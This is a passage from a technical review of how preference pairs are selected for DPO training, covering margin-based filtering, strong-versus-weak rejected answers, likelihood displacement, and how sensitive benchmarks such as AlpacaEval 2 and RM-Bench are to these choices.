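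Huang and colleagues selected the top 40% of pairs and found that their measure did better than either margin alone. An independent test by Zhang and colleagues partly supports this finding. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates against each model's starting version on AlpacaEval prompts.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
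| All pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Filtered by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Selected by Huang and colleagues' measure | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| Selected by Zhang and colleagues' method | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Pairs that Zhang and colleagues' method dropped | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Zhang and colleagues' method keeps pairs with mid-range values of both the implicit reward difference and the amount a pair's loss falls when the model trains on a validation set. They chose the middle after an experiment in which they divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by estimated benefit to the validation set. Training on the bottom third worsened predictions on 300 other pairs. Training on the top third improved them at first and then led to overfitting, while training on the middle third improved them steadily.

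This method discards the pairs with the largest implicit margins, which a minimum threshold would keep. The results therefore support removing some pairs, but not the rule that a wider margin is better.

### Strong answers against weak ones

Developers can create wide pairs without ratings by treating a strong model's answer as preferred and a weaker model's answer as rejected. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* which weaker model should write the rejected answers. They trained student models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. Each preferred answer was a correct solution from GPT-4o, and each rejected answer failed at least one automatic test.

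Rejected answers from models smaller than the student always gave better results than the student's own mistakes. For a 14-billion-parameter student, the rejected answers were a mix of mistakes from the student's original version and from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. As the Llama model's share rose from 0% to 100%, the student's success rate on new problems rose from 59.7% to 63.3%.

These experiments separate the effect of comparison from that of imitation better than MixDPO does. Cai and colleagues ran one control that continued ordinary fine-tuning on the same preferred answers, without any rejected ones, and another that replaced each rejected answer with gibberish of the same length. For the three larger students, training with gibberish gave nearly the same result as fine-tuning alone. Real wrong answers did better than gibberish at every size, even when they were assigned to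 the wrong prompts, so the students learned something from the rejected answers.

Much of what the student learned from the mismatched answers was general. Shuffling the pieces of code in them destroyed the programs, but the shuffled answers still gave results up to 0.7 points better than gibberish did. A student can evidently benefit from pairs that contain no information about why a particular solution is wrong.

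*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference training can work even when the preferred answer is weak. If the preferred answer is worse than what the model would already write, imitation is unlikely to explain the improvement, so the model must be learning from the difference between the two answers.

Assuming that the strong model always wins can lose information, though. In a separate set of runs, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* compared a rule that always preferred GPT-4o's answer with one that preferred the higher-rated answer, even if it was the student's. The length-controlled win rate was 35.2% when GPT-4o always won and 43.9% when the ratings decided. The raw win rates were almost equal, at about 42%, so the advantage depends on the correction for length.

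### Why DPO may favour wide pairs

For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, one small DPO update changes the model's parameters in proportion to

β · σ(−m) · (gₐ − g_b).

Here m is the implicit reward difference, and gₐ and g_b are the directions in parameter space that make each answer more probable. At the start m is zero, so σ(−m) is one-half for every pair. The size of the first update then depends on how much gₐ and g_b differ, that is, on how different the answers are under the model.

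These updates partly cancel when the labels disagree. With 100 pairs that all differ in the same way and by the same amount, a gap of 0.5 produces about 62 labels that push the model one way and 38 that push it back, for a net push of 24. A gap of 3 produces about 95 and 5, for a net push of 90. The wide pairs move the model nearly four times as far in the right direction, although each label on a close pair gives about five times as much information about the size of the gap.

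That extra information helps only if training continues until the model fits the win rates. Many of these runs make one pass through the data at a low learning rate. Gao and colleagues counted a pair as learned once its implicit reward difference stayed above 0.4, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 60%. At that point σ(−m) is still 0.40, so a learned pair keeps 80% of its original weight. A model this early in training is still learning which direction to move in, and wide pairs indicate that direction more reliably.

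#### When both answers become less likely

DPO can also lower the probability of the preferred answer. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so the loss falls even if both drop, as long as the rejected answer's drops further. This effect, called likelihood displacement, can raise the probability of answers that no judge has seen.

DPO is more likely to lower the probability of the preferred answer when the two answers are similar, because their log-probabilities then have similar gradients, gₐ for the preferred answer and g_b for the rejected one. To a first approximation, one update changes the log-probability of the preferred answer in proportion to gₐ·gₐ − gₐ·g_b, and that of the rejected answer in proportion to gₐ·g_b − g_b·g_b. Suppose gₐ·gₐ is 4 and g_b·g_b is 9. If the answers have little in common and gₐ·g_b is 1, the log-probability of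 the preferred answer rises by 3 units and that of the rejected one falls by 8. If the answers are similar and gₐ·g_b is 5, the preferred answer falls by 1 and the rejected one by 4, so the difference between them still widens.

This is a reason to be careful with answers that share much of their content, but such answers need not be close in value. A correct program and a copy with one fatal error share most of their text, while the answers in many trade-off pairs have little in common. In UltraFeedback, answers with close ratings tended to be further apart in meaning, so filtering on ratings would be a poor way to prevent displacement.

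Pang and colleagues tested a more direct filter that scores each pair by its risk of displacement. Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 9.4% with DPO on all pairs, 8.1% on the safest 90%, and 6.2% on the safest 50%. Three modified losses meant to prevent displacement also did worse than ordinary DPO, with win rates of 4.3% to 4.6%. These results don't support discarding pairs because of displacement, but displacement could still be harmful, since the methods may have needed different settings.

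#### Different content with equal quality

Cai and colleagues came closest to separating differences in content from differences in quality. They had each source model write eight candidate answers per prompt, then chose rejected answers that the student was either more or less likely to write. They kept a prompt only if the choices passed the same fraction of tests and had nearly the same length. For a 1.5-billion-parameter source model, the less likely answers gave a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for the more likely ones.

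The quality gap was the same on this measure, so the improvement must come from something else about the rejected answers. The researchers suggest that an answer the student is likely to write shares many features with the correct one, which leaves less for DPO to contrast. For example, when the task is to find the largest number in a list, code that finds the smallest gets the central idea wrong, while code that finds the largest but never returns a negative number gets only a detail wrong. The second mistake may still be the one a good programmer most needs to correct.

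### Whether the benchmarks could detect the loss

A margin filter should harm fine distinctions most, and AlpacaEval 2 is poorly suited to measuring them. Suppose a model wins 15% of its comparisons, and a filter then makes a fifth of its answers worse by 0.5 log-odds, the value of a clear layout in the earlier example. Its win rate would fall by only about 1.1 points. With 805 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 1.3 points, so one evaluation of each model would probably not be enough to detect the loss. Detecting it reliably would take about 9,000 prompts if the two evaluations were independent, and possibly fewer if both models answered the same prompts.

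The low win rates make this worse, because most comparisons against a much stronger model are wide pairs, where a small improvement rarely changes which answer wins. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models directly would be more sensitive, because their answers should be closer in quality.

The judges also tend to reward the qualities that models learn most easily from wide pairs. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* used GPT-4o as teacher, judge and one of the opponents, and acknowledges that part of its gain may come from sounding like GPT-4o. It also cites Zheng and colleagues, whose program reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 by always giving the same specially written reply. Pang and colleagues added tests of knowledge and reasoning, where MixDPO averaged 62.8% and DPO 62.1% with Llama 3 8B, but these tests don't measure which of two acceptable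 answers people prefer.

Automatic tests of code avoid the judge's biases. Cai and colleagues used 5,000 held-out problems with four attempts at each, which makes differences of one or two points easier to detect. But these tests only separate code that passes from code that fails, so they don't measure whether a model has learned to write slightly clearer code.

Some reward-model benchmarks are better suited to the question. RM-Bench, from 2024, pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and checks whether a reward model still scores the correct answer higher when the wrong one is longer or better formatted. RewardBench 2, from 2025, includes questions with several equally good answers, and a reward model must score all of them above the wrong answers without strongly favouring one good answer over another. A reward model could fail the first test if the filter made its learned values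 too coarse, and the second if the filter exaggerated small differences.

Accuracy on held-out close pairs is a simpler measure, but it doesn't always predict how well a model writes, as the adaptive-margin experiments on UltraFeedback showed. Either the extra accuracy in those experiments came from learning the judge's quirks, or the benchmark didn't detect finer preferences that the model had learned. Having several people label a random sample of close pairs would help distinguish between these explanations.
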